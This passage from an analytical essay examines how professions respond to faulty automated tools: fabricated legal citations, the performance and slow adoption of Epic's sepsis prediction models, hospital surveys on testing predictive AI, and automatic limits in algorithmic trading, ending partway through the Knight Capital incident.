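The errors at the bottom of the table seem to be becoming more common. Calvert quotes the court's observation in *Fletcher* that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Better AI tools may partly explain this. More lawyers may also be running the easy checks, which remove the easy errors and leave the others. Most of the citations disputed in *Huynh* would pass a check limited to whether the case exists.

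Checkers also flag some real cases, such as unpublished ones missing from their databases. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 citations are fabricated, and a checker catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the real ones. It raises about 109 flags, and only about one in 12 is a fabrication. Looking up 109 citations is still far less work than looking up 10,000, but a lawyer who has seen 11 false alarms may assume the twelfth flag is false too.

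Steven Schwartz did much the same in *Mata* when his own search did not find *Varghese*. A checker would have added nothing to what he already knew. He lacked a rule that any case nobody can find must be removed from the brief.

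## Replacing a failed tool: the Epic sepsis model

Law firms and courts responded to fabricated citations mostly by telling lawyers to check more. Epic instead built a better sepsis model after researchers showed that its widely used one worked poorly. A better model can help even if its users are no more careful than before, but only in the hospitals that install it.

### How hospitals use the model

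Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Version 1 is a logistic regression, a formula that combines data from a patient's record, such as test results and medications, into a risk score. Epic built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits), as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports. The software updates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes.

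Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. At Harris Health in Houston, a score of 6 brings up a warning when a doctor or nurse opens the patient's chart. Someone then has to examine the patient and decide whether to order tests or antibiotics. Staff also have to keep watching patients who trigger no alert, because the model may have missed them.

False alarms are easy to notice, and in April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

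Missed cases are much harder to notice. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis when the model gave no alert sees this as part of her job and has little reason to report a software error. To learn how often the model misses sepsis, someone has to compare its scores with what happened to thousands of patients.

### The 2021 study

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that comparison at Michigan. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%).

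The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a different measure. The study's totals are for an alert threshold of 6.

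| Hospitalizations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

By this count, the model classified about 80% of hospitalizations correctly, but software that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time because most patients don't have sepsis. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are more useful measures. The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

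The count of 843 correct alerts overstates the model's benefit, because doctors had already begun treating most of those patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each one in which an alert might have led to earlier treatment.

Epic's better figures came partly from a different definition of sepsis. The company counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

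An alert is of little use once a doctor already suspects sepsis. A later Michigan study of version 1, which covered 77,000 adults, compared the model's accuracy at different stages of care. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* gives results equivalent to an AUROC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

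### What Epic changed

Epic released version 2 in November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study. Its changes closely match the criticisms. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents show that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it.

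Version 1 added up the weight it gave to each fact about a patient. The new model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the ones before it, so it can learn, for example, that a fast heartbeat matters more when blood pressure is low.

Local training takes some work. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, prepared version 2. Epic supplied the model's structure and list of inputs. The health system matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters. Before deciding whether to use the model, the health system ran it for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores.

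### Version 2 at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2 so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model to their own patients. Version 1 kept running in the background after they switched, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

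Version 2 did better at every site and on every measure. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At alert thresholds where each model caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for version 2 and 7% to 14% for version 1. Epic's own tests of version 2 had produced AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results were consistent with the developer's figures.

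| Version 2, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity (share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert) | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

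Most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. Of 1,000 Michigan encounters, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of those, or about 25. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Of the 188 flagged patients, then, about 13% develop sepsis.

That 13% is almost the same as the 12% that the 2021 study found for version 1. Version 2 also flags a similar share of patients, 19% compared with 18%, but it catches 60% of sepsis cases, while version 1 caught 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included emergency visits. Still, a Michigan nurse who judged the model by its false alarms might not notice that it had improved.

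Version 2 also has a gap in the first hour of care. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores until complete blood count results are available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour without these results. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are counted as misses, the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught falls from 60% to about 42%.

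### The choice of measure

The results so far count each patient once, no matter how many alerts that patient triggers. But clinicians receive alerts one at a time, and an alert on Monday is not much help if the patient develops sepsis on Friday. A prediction-level analysis instead scores each prediction by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured performance both by patient and by prediction across 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. When measured by patient, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When measured by prediction, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and a positive predictive value of 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

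The patient-level method favors the model. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, so they have fewer chances to trigger a false alarm.

Tufts had not tuned its version of the model to its own patients, and its researchers calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission, then averaged the results. Calculating it by hour is probably a harder test, because the model's score can't benefit from sepsis being more common soon after patients arrive. At the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, the prediction-level AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Clinicians there would still have had to handle 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis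 within 12 hours.

Many of those high scores belong to the same patient, whom a nurse doesn't need to examine again every 15 minutes. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress the alert that would have come just before sepsis began. The simulation probably overstates the harm, since a doctor who saw the first alert may still be monitoring the patient.

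The best way to count depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. If they add patients to a watchlist that a sepsis team reviews, the patient-level figures are a fair guide. If they are pop-ups that interrupt doctors, the prediction-level figures are closer to what the doctors experience.

The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores produced an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three established definitions, so a hospital could report a higher figure by choosing a different definition.

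Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined outside tests of Epic's predictive tools. For the sepsis model, they pooled three studies with more than 900,000 encounters and got an AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Results at individual hospitals ran from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to the model's performance at any one of them. Epic's figures were also too high for its models of hospital readmission and death within a year, but about right for its model of patient deterioration.

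Epic responded in a statement to TechTarget, reported in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models. It said that its current sepsis model can be tuned to each site and that researchers had validated the model at four health systems. Epic added that its guidance to customers already recommends local validation and customization.

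All three sepsis studies tested version 1, so Epic is right that the 0.65 figure doesn't apply to version 2. But many of Epic's customers were still using version 1.

### The hospitals that kept version 1

Dutta and colleagues report that Epic counted 125 health care organizations using version 1 and 78 using version 2 in May 2025, two and a half years after version 2 came out. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. If each organization used only one version, a little under half had the new one. At a rate of 17 more organizations every three months, it would take about a year and a half for another 100 to adopt version 2.

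These counts leave out hospitals that stopped using the model altogether. STAT reported in May 2026 that version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, but it is unclear how many hospitals turned them off.

At least one health system, Harris Health, started using version 1 after the 2021 study. It turned the model on across its hospitals on December 4, 2022, shortly after Epic released version 2. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters that began in Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

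Michigan used version 1 for its alerts until November 2024, more than three years after the study in which researchers there exposed the model's weakness, so the delay can't have been due to ignorance of the problem.

The work of switching may partly explain why some organizations stayed on version 1. The studies don't include the cost of a switch, but Epic recommends training version 2 on at least 35,000 encounters. MetroHealth, with more than 100,000 encounters a year, collects that many in about four months, while a hospital with 10,000 a year would need three and a half years of records. Staff must also match the inputs and choose a threshold. They can't safely copy another hospital's threshold, since Michigan needed 14 to catch 60% of cases and Emory needed 37. The organizations that had switched by August 2025 averaged nearly eight hospitals each, which is consistent with large systems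 with data specialists switching first. But there is no hospital count for version 1, so it's unclear whether the organizations that stayed on it were smaller.

Other hospitals may have been satisfied with version 1. According to the University of Michigan article *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses, so a community hospital could reasonably discount results from Michigan. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that some organizations using version 1 had published good results, including antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. Epic noted that those organizations used different workflows, and a good workflow may get some benefit even from a weak model.

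In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's director of nursing informatics promoted a favorable study from MetroHealth. MetroHealth still switched to version 2 in October 2023, before Michigan did, so it was evidently willing to try the new version despite good results with the old one. Other satisfied hospitals may have judged the model by a generous measure or not measured its performance at all, since many hospitals adopt such models without testing them.

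The remaining explanation is inertia, and the evidence for it is only indirect. Hospitals keep version 1 by default, and replacing it requires several people to find time for a project. Turning it off isn't easy either, because guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis and regulators judge hospitals on their sepsis care. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that their four sites depended on the models for clinical care. Some hospitals may also be waiting for a competitor's product. STAT reports that the Food and Drug Administration cleared one from Bayesian Health in May 2026.

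Organizations have probably been slow to replace version 1 more because of limited staff and inertia than because they are satisfied with it, given that even Michigan took so long. Epic could test this by asking those that still use it why they haven't switched and whether they have measured how well it works for them.

### A better tool with the same checks

The four health systems that switched changed the model that triggered the alerts and kept the rest of the workflow the same. This is close to a pure case of repairing a tool without changing how people check it. The alerts became more accurate without anyone having to remember the 2021 study or be more careful because of it.

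But clinicians still have to examine the patients the model flags. If each exam takes ten minutes, Michigan's staff spend about 80 minutes for every sepsis case the model catches, and OHSU's staff spend about 40. A hospital that can't spare the time will get little from the better model, because its staff will learn to dismiss the alerts.

A better model could also make staff less watchful of patients who trigger no alert, as students in the Berlin experiments were when their aid gave no alert. Suppose clinicians promptly treat every sepsis patient the model flags and catch 80% of the others in time. With a model that flags 33 of 100 cases, as version 1 did in the 2021 study, about 87 patients get prompt treatment. With one that flags 60, the number rises to 92. But if clinicians trust the new model so much that they catch only 60% of the unflagged cases, the number falls to 84, below the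 original 87. In this example, the better model helps only if clinicians still catch at least two-thirds of the cases it misses.

No study has measured whether that happened. Research on version 2 has tested the model's predictions, but not how closely clinicians watch unflagged patients or whether fewer people die of sepsis. Hospitals could find out by comparing how quickly patients with sepsis but no alert received antibiotics before and after the switch.

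The repair's other weakness is that it spread slowly. When Westlaw and Lexis removed the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion, every lawyer who used them got the fix at once. Epic's customers each had to install version 2, and the local training that probably makes it more accurate also makes it harder to install. Epic could set a date for retiring version 1, which would force its remaining users to decide. But if it moved too fast, a hospital without the staff to install version 2 might have no sepsis alerts. Before any deadline, those hospitals could run version 2 silently alongside version 1 for a few months and compare the results on their own patients.

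## Local testing of predictive models in hospitals

A hospital can test any model on its own patients before relying on it, and keep testing it afterwards. Hospitals that did this with Epic's first sepsis model could learn how well it worked for them without waiting for the Michigan study. Local validation takes data and staff that many hospitals lack, but surveys suggest it has become more thorough.

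### How a hospital tests a model

The hospital first chooses the outcome that the model should predict and finds out which patients had it. This choice affects whether the test can detect bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for care-management programs, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted patients' future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. A hospital that tested the algorithm only against costs would have missed this bias, because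 finding it required testing against patients' health.

Next, the hospital runs the model silently, scoring current patients without showing clinicians the results. This step is needed because old records include details that staff entered too late for a live model to use. Hiding the scores also keeps the model from changing the outcomes. If a nurse sees an alert and prevents a fall, the alert looks like a false alarm.

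The silent run gives the hospital the numbers it needs to set a threshold. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients deteriorate. A threshold of 50 flags 300 patients and catches 90 of the 200, and a threshold of 30 flags 1,000 and catches 140. At the lower threshold, staff examine about seven patients for each one they catch, but the 700 extra exams catch only 50 more patients, or one for every 14 exams. If an exam takes ten minutes, catching each of those 50 takes two hours and 20 minutes of staff time, and the hospital has to decide whether it can spare that.

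After launch, the hospital monitors the model for drift, a change in its performance as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. The share of patients flagged is easy to track and would reveal a sudden jump like the one in sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived. A slow loss of accuracy is harder to spot because someone has to keep collecting outcomes, and clinicians can change those outcomes by acting on the alerts.

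*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes a local test at Stanford of a model that identifies hospital patients who may need a conversation about the care they want near the end of life. The researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a set time, and used the answers as the outcome, so the test measured the model's agreement with clinicians' judgment rather than with actual deaths. Among 225 patients, the model flagged 69% of those whose death would not have surprised the clinicians. Of the patients it flagged, 80% were in that group.

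For Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other", only 29% of flags were correct. Clinicians were worried about 16% of these patients, compared with 44% overall, and that difference alone would lower the share of correct flags to about 50%. The remaining drop to 29% could be due to bias or chance. Many other groups had fewer than ten patients for a given measure, too few to judge.

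The Stanford audit, which also covered a second model and other departments, took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. It needed analysts with access to patient records and clinicians to label the patients. Few hospitals could do this for every model at once. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the effort to the risk.

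Small hospitals also have too few patients with the outcome to test a model precisely. Stanford's 69% comes from 99 such patients, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 330. If the outcome occurs in 2% of stays, a hospital with 1,000 stays a year would need more than 16 years to collect that many. It would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

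### What hospitals report

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology each year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers from hospitals with predictive models in their electronic records.

| Hospitals that tested models on local data | 2023 | 2024 |
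| --- | --- | --- |
| All or most models, for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models, for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models, for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least a few models, for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models, after deployment | not asked | 58% |
| At least a few models, after deployment | not asked | 79% |

The share of hospitals that tested any of their models barely changed. Nearly all of the increase came from hospitals that went from testing some of their models to testing most of them.

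An earlier study in the journal Health Affairs, summarized in the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, found that 61% of hospitals tested their predictive models for accuracy in 2023 and 44% tested them for bias. MedTech Dive specifies that these are shares of the hospitals that used predictive models. The study almost certainly counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, because its figures are close to Chang and colleagues' figures for that group and far from the 80% and 73% that tested at least a few. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a separate analysis of the same surveys, also found that testing increased, from about 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 45% to 57% for bias.

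*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the 2024 survey, 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias. It included hospitals that used models only outside the electronic record, which may explain much of the difference. Mixing these sources can produce very different trends. Accuracy testing rose five points from the 61% in Health Affairs if the 2024 figure is 66%, but 21 points if it is the 82% that tested at least a few models.

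These figures are all self-reported, usually by one person per hospital, and a single test done years ago counts as much as a careful one done last month. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know how many models their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know how many it had tested for bias. Judging by the percentages, Chang and colleagues appear to have left these respondents in the totals, in which case only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested no models for accuracy.

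The survey's response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The researchers weighted the answers to adjust for differences in hospitals' size, ownership and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that skip the survey because they have no testing to report.

Hospitals in the same system may also give the same answer. For-profit hospitals reported the same rate of testing for accuracy as for bias, 85% in the first year and 83% in the second, as one would expect if a few chains answered for all their hospitals. Ignoring the weights, two systems with 60 hospitals each could have produced almost the whole eight-point rise in accuracy testing by changing their answer from "some" to "most".

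Newer figures on testing are not yet available. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses the 2025 survey but reports only which tools hospitals use. The American Hospital Association included its questions about testing in both the *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) and the *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026), so two more years of data should follow.

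### Which hospitals test

The increase was very uneven. The table gives Chang and colleagues' figures for the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models. They don't name the leading vendor of electronic records, but it is Epic.

| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
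| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| With the leading vendor's records | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| With other vendors' records | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023, hospitals with higher margins were more likely to test their predictive models, as were those that built their own. Paige Nong, who led the Health Affairs study, told the University of Minnesota that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and test them in-house, while others buy models "off the shelf". Duke Health, for example, has a permanent program to evaluate and monitor its AI tools (Duke-Margolis, 2026).

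Independent hospitals are less likely to test their predictive models, but they are also less likely to have any. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals had predictive AI in their records, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. Combined with the testing rates, these figures imply that about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of system hospitals used predictive AI without testing most of it for accuracy, or without knowing whether they had. More than two-thirds of all hospitals belong to systems, so about two-thirds of the hospitals with this problem do too. Many of these system hospitals have the data to test their models and could probably borrow the staff from a sister hospital.

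### Did failures cause the increase?

The surveys can't show whether hospitals tested predictive models more after the care-management study in 2019 or the Michigan sepsis study in 2021, because there are no comparable figures from before 2023.

The care-management algorithm is a good test case because its failure was widely reported and the response is partly known. The developer repeated the researchers' analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with them on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told it to investigate. Researchers also developed ways to look for similar problems. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and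 colleagues, 2022) describes one of these and its trial on models of hospital readmission.

Much less is known about the hospitals. The 84% comes from the developer's data, and nobody seems to have published how many hospitals switched to a fairer version or who entered their programs afterwards. The best available clue comes from the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, which reports that hospitals in 2023 were less likely to test models for outpatient follow-up and billing than models for clinical care. The care-management algorithm picked outpatients for extra help, so four years after the best-known case of bias in hospital software, hospitals were giving the most similar models less scrutiny than others.

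From 2023 to 2024, the share of hospitals testing most of their models rose 13 points for bias and eight points for accuracy. Bias testing started lower and had more room to grow. The share not testing most of their models fell by a little over a fifth on both measures, so bias doesn't seem to have received special attention.

Another possible cause is HTI-1, a federal rule finalized in late 2023 that required vendors of certified health record software to disclose how their predictive tools were built and tested. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* gives the compliance date as December 31, 2024, three months after that year's survey closed. Hospitals and vendors may have prepared early, but the rule didn't require hospitals to test anything. It also covered vendors other than Epic, and accuracy testing did not rise among their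 customers.

A 2024 civil rights rule directly required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals had until May 2025 to comply, so the rule can explain the increase only if they started early. Hospitals searching for such inputs would also have missed the care-management algorithm, which did not use race.

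New committees may have helped. In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. Earlier surveys did not include this question, so it is unclear how many of those committees were new.

The pattern in the table points most strongly to Epic and large systems, but the two overlap, and Chang and colleagues do not separate their effects. Accuracy testing rose 11 points among hospitals using the leading vendor's records and fell one point among the rest. By 2023 Epic was recommending local training for its new sepsis model, and hospitals that retrain a model have most of what they need to test it. Epic released free software for local testing in 2024, probably too late to affect many of that year's answers.

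But Epic's customers were also the hospitals with the flawed sepsis model, so they had the most reason to learn from its failure. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by checking whether hospitals that had used the first version also began testing other companies' models more. If they did, the failure probably made them more careful. If they tested only Epic's models, the vendor's help more likely explains the testing.

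The failures may have affected hospitals indirectly, through regulation. Everson and colleagues cite the care-management study and the Michigan study among the concerns that led policymakers to seek guidelines for AI in health care. Two of the three work for the federal office that wrote HTI-1, so they are well placed to know. If they are right, a published failure can still influence hospitals years later, even if few people there remember it, but only while the rule is in force.

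### The retreat from disclosure rules

HTI-1 was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). From January 2025, its main provisions on AI required vendors to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as its intended use, known risks, training data and performance. They also required vendors to manage the tools' risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements.

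The government proposed the HTI-5 rule in December 2025 and finalized it on October 26, 2026. The final version removes 14 of the 60 criteria for certifying health record software, down from 34 in the proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). But it still drops the AI disclosures, often called model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). According to the text of the rule, most of the changes take effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on January 1 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

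The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency justified the proposal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. This is a fair challenge, because a busy nurse is unlikely to read 31 facts about a sepsis alert. The vendor's performance figures can also mislead, as Epic's did for its first sepsis model. But two years is a short time to demonstrate a benefit, and the disclosures, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal, could help a hospital even if no nurse read them. For example, a hospital analyst who learned that Epic had counted billed cases of sepsis would have had a reason to distrust its accuracy figures before running any test.

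Hospitals that can't test models themselves probably lose the most. A large hospital system can demand the same information in its contract with a vendor, or measure the model's performance itself. A critical access hospital has little bargaining power and too few patients for a precise test. The 2025 survey could show whether the disclosures reached such hospitals. It asked whether they had information on how their tools were developed and tested, and whether the staff who used the tools could see it. The 2026 form keeps the question about having the information but drops the one about staff access.

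### Testing generative AI

Hospitals have adopted generative AI much faster than they adopted predictive models. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their electronic records in 2024, and Richwine and colleagues found that 61% did in 2025. Including tools outside the record, the share of hospitals using generative AI in 2025 was 77%, and the most common use was drafting notes from recordings of patient visits.

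It isn't yet known whether hospitals that test their predictive models also test their generative AI tools. The 2024 survey covered testing only for predictive models, and the results of the 2025 questions on generative AI are unpublished. The closest evidence is on which hospitals adopted generative AI first. Everson and colleagues counted three practices: testing most predictive models for accuracy, testing most of them for bias, and monitoring most of them after launch. In 2024, 61% of hospitals that did only one of these already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to use it within a year. Everson and colleagues suggest that the more thorough hospitals wanted stronger evidence before adopting it.

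Hospitals that did none of the three were the least likely to have adopted generative AI, at 28%. But there were enough of them that, by these figures, they made up nearly a quarter of the adopters among hospitals that used predictive models.

Skill at testing predictive models may not carry over easily to tools that write text. A hospital can compare thousands of sepsis scores with outcomes automatically, but someone has to read AI-written discharge summaries against the patients' charts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of summaries contain a serious error, a hospital would need to check about 300 and find no serious errors. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours, and the hospital may have to repeat the work when the vendor updates the model.

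## Automatic limits in algorithmic trading

A person can check an AI-written discharge summary in ten minutes, but nobody can check every order from a trading algorithm that can send hundreds a second. Trading firms and exchanges therefore rely on hard limits, which block an order automatically and which the person placing the order can't dismiss. Firms also use advisory warnings, which that person can dismiss.

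A hard limit can keep working after everyone has forgotten the accident that led to it, but someone has to install it in every system that needs it, set it at a useful level, and notice if it stops working.

### Where a limit can stop an order

When an investor wants to buy 100,000 shares, the broker's order management system records a parent order for the full amount. Buying them all at once could push up the price, so an execution algorithm splits the parent order into many small child orders, often spread over the day. A router then sends the child orders to exchanges.

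Each step can have its own limit. The order management system can reject a parent order above a certain value. The execution algorithm can suspend trading in a share whose price has moved too far. The router can block purchases beyond the number of shares in the parent order, and the firm can cut off all its orders once its total position gets too large. The exchange can reject an oversized order or one at an extreme price.

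A limit can't catch an error that occurs after the order has passed it. Even if a firm checks every parent order, its router can still send the same child order a thousand times.

### The Flash Crash and price bands

On May 6, 2010, many US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The following April, the stock exchanges filed a plan with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to prevent a repeat. The plan gives each share a price band, and trading venues must prevent trades outside it. During regular hours, if a share's price is stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange must pause trading, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The pauses allow for large, justified price moves. If a drug company's main product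 fails a trial, for example, its shares should fall, and traders need time to work out how far.

In a letter about the limit up-limit down plan, the exchanges say they believe its price bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades. The exchanges run the bands, so they aren't neutral judges. Crashes as large as the one in 2010 are also too rare for a count of later ones to show whether the bands work. A better test would compare shares that just reached the edge of their bands with shares that fell almost as far but didn't reach it. It should also cover trading just before a pause, since traders who expect one might rush to sell and make the fall worse.

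Price bands protect investors from trading at extreme prices. They do much less to protect a firm from its own faulty algorithm, which can lose huge sums on millions of trades at prices within the bands.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, its order router made unwanted trades. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

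The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on any server with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on a server without it.

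Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, normally a sensible precaution, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight emailed a group of staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

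When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg then started on those too.

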